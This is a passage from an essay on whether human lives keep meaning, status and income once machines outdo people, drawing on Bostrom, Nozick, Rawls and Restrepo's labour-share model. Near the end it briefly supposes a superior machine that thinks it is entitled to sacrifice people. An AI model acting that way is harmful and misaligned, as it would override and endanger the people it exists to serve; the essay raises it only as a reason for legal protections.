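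In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom takes this problem further than Danaher does. He points out that in a world where machines can do everything better, people would lose much more than their jobs. They might have no need to exercise if a pill worked better, or to choose their own furniture if a machine knew what they would like. Even some of what parents do for their children might be redundant.

Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People could have enormous pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals. Some purposes would also survive without any pretence, because they require a particular person, however badly that person does the task. If you promised your grandmother that you would keep up a family tradition, a robot can't keep the promise for you. A friend's presence at a funeral matters because of who the friend is.

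That is the best answer to Restrepo's worry about not being missed, because most people would still have someone who missed them. It won't satisfy everyone, since a person who wanted to discover a law of nature may not be consoled by knowing that others enjoy their company.

### Does worth depend on rank?

Nearly everyone already knows that somebody else does their job better, and most could name several colleagues who do. Being outclassed in this way doesn't usually lead them to conclude that their lives have no point.

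In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gives the most persuasive reason to think that rank still matters. He imagines a man in an isolated mountain village who can make 15 basketball shots out of 150, while everyone else can make only one. The whole village thinks he is very good. Then Jerry West, one of the greatest professionals of the time, visits. The man shoots as well as before, but he can no longer think he is good at it. Nozick concludes that we have no standard for doing something well apart from how others do it.

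Experiments partly support his view. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked people whether they would rather earn $50,000 where others earned $25,000, or $100,000 where others earned $200,000. About half chose the lower income that put them ahead of others. But most people preferred longer holidays, even if others had longer ones still. So people seem to care about rank for some goods and hardly at all for others.

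Whom people compare themselves with also matters. West upset the villager because he was another man playing the same game. If a machine that never missed had arrived instead, the villagers might have admired it and kept holding their own contests, as chess players do. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that self-respect needs the appreciation of people who share our interests, and that a modest local club can provide it. Most people don't base their self-respect on being the best in the world, so they could keep it in a world with superintelligence. The few people at the very top have more to lose. Many others look up to them, and a child who dreams of being a great scientist might find that the position no longer exists.

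### What a better brain couldn't repair

Improving people's minds would help with some of these losses, even if people never overtook the machines. People could follow more of what machines discover, play harder games and enjoy music or mathematics that is beyond them now. Chalmers wants people to be the machines' peers, but only integration could achieve that, and it might come too late or change people too much.

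Enhancement would do much less for their income. In Restrepo's model, someone who becomes twice as productive at everything earns twice as much. But if everyone's productivity and computing power both doubled, *C* / (*Q* + *C*) would be unchanged. If computing power doubled every year, doubling everyone's productivity would delay the decline in labour's share by one year.

Owning the machines would help people far more than enhancement would. A person who learned to answer two letters an hour instead of one would earn ten cents an hour. Her neighbour who owned the machine and rented it out for a dollar an hour would earn ten times as much, before running costs, without being any cleverer. Enhancement also wouldn't give people a right to stay on land that machines could use more profitably, or protect them from a superior being that thinks it is entitled to sacrifice them. They would need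 laws for that, and enough power to have them enforced. Money and rights have limits too. Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, quit playing for reasons other than a lack of money.
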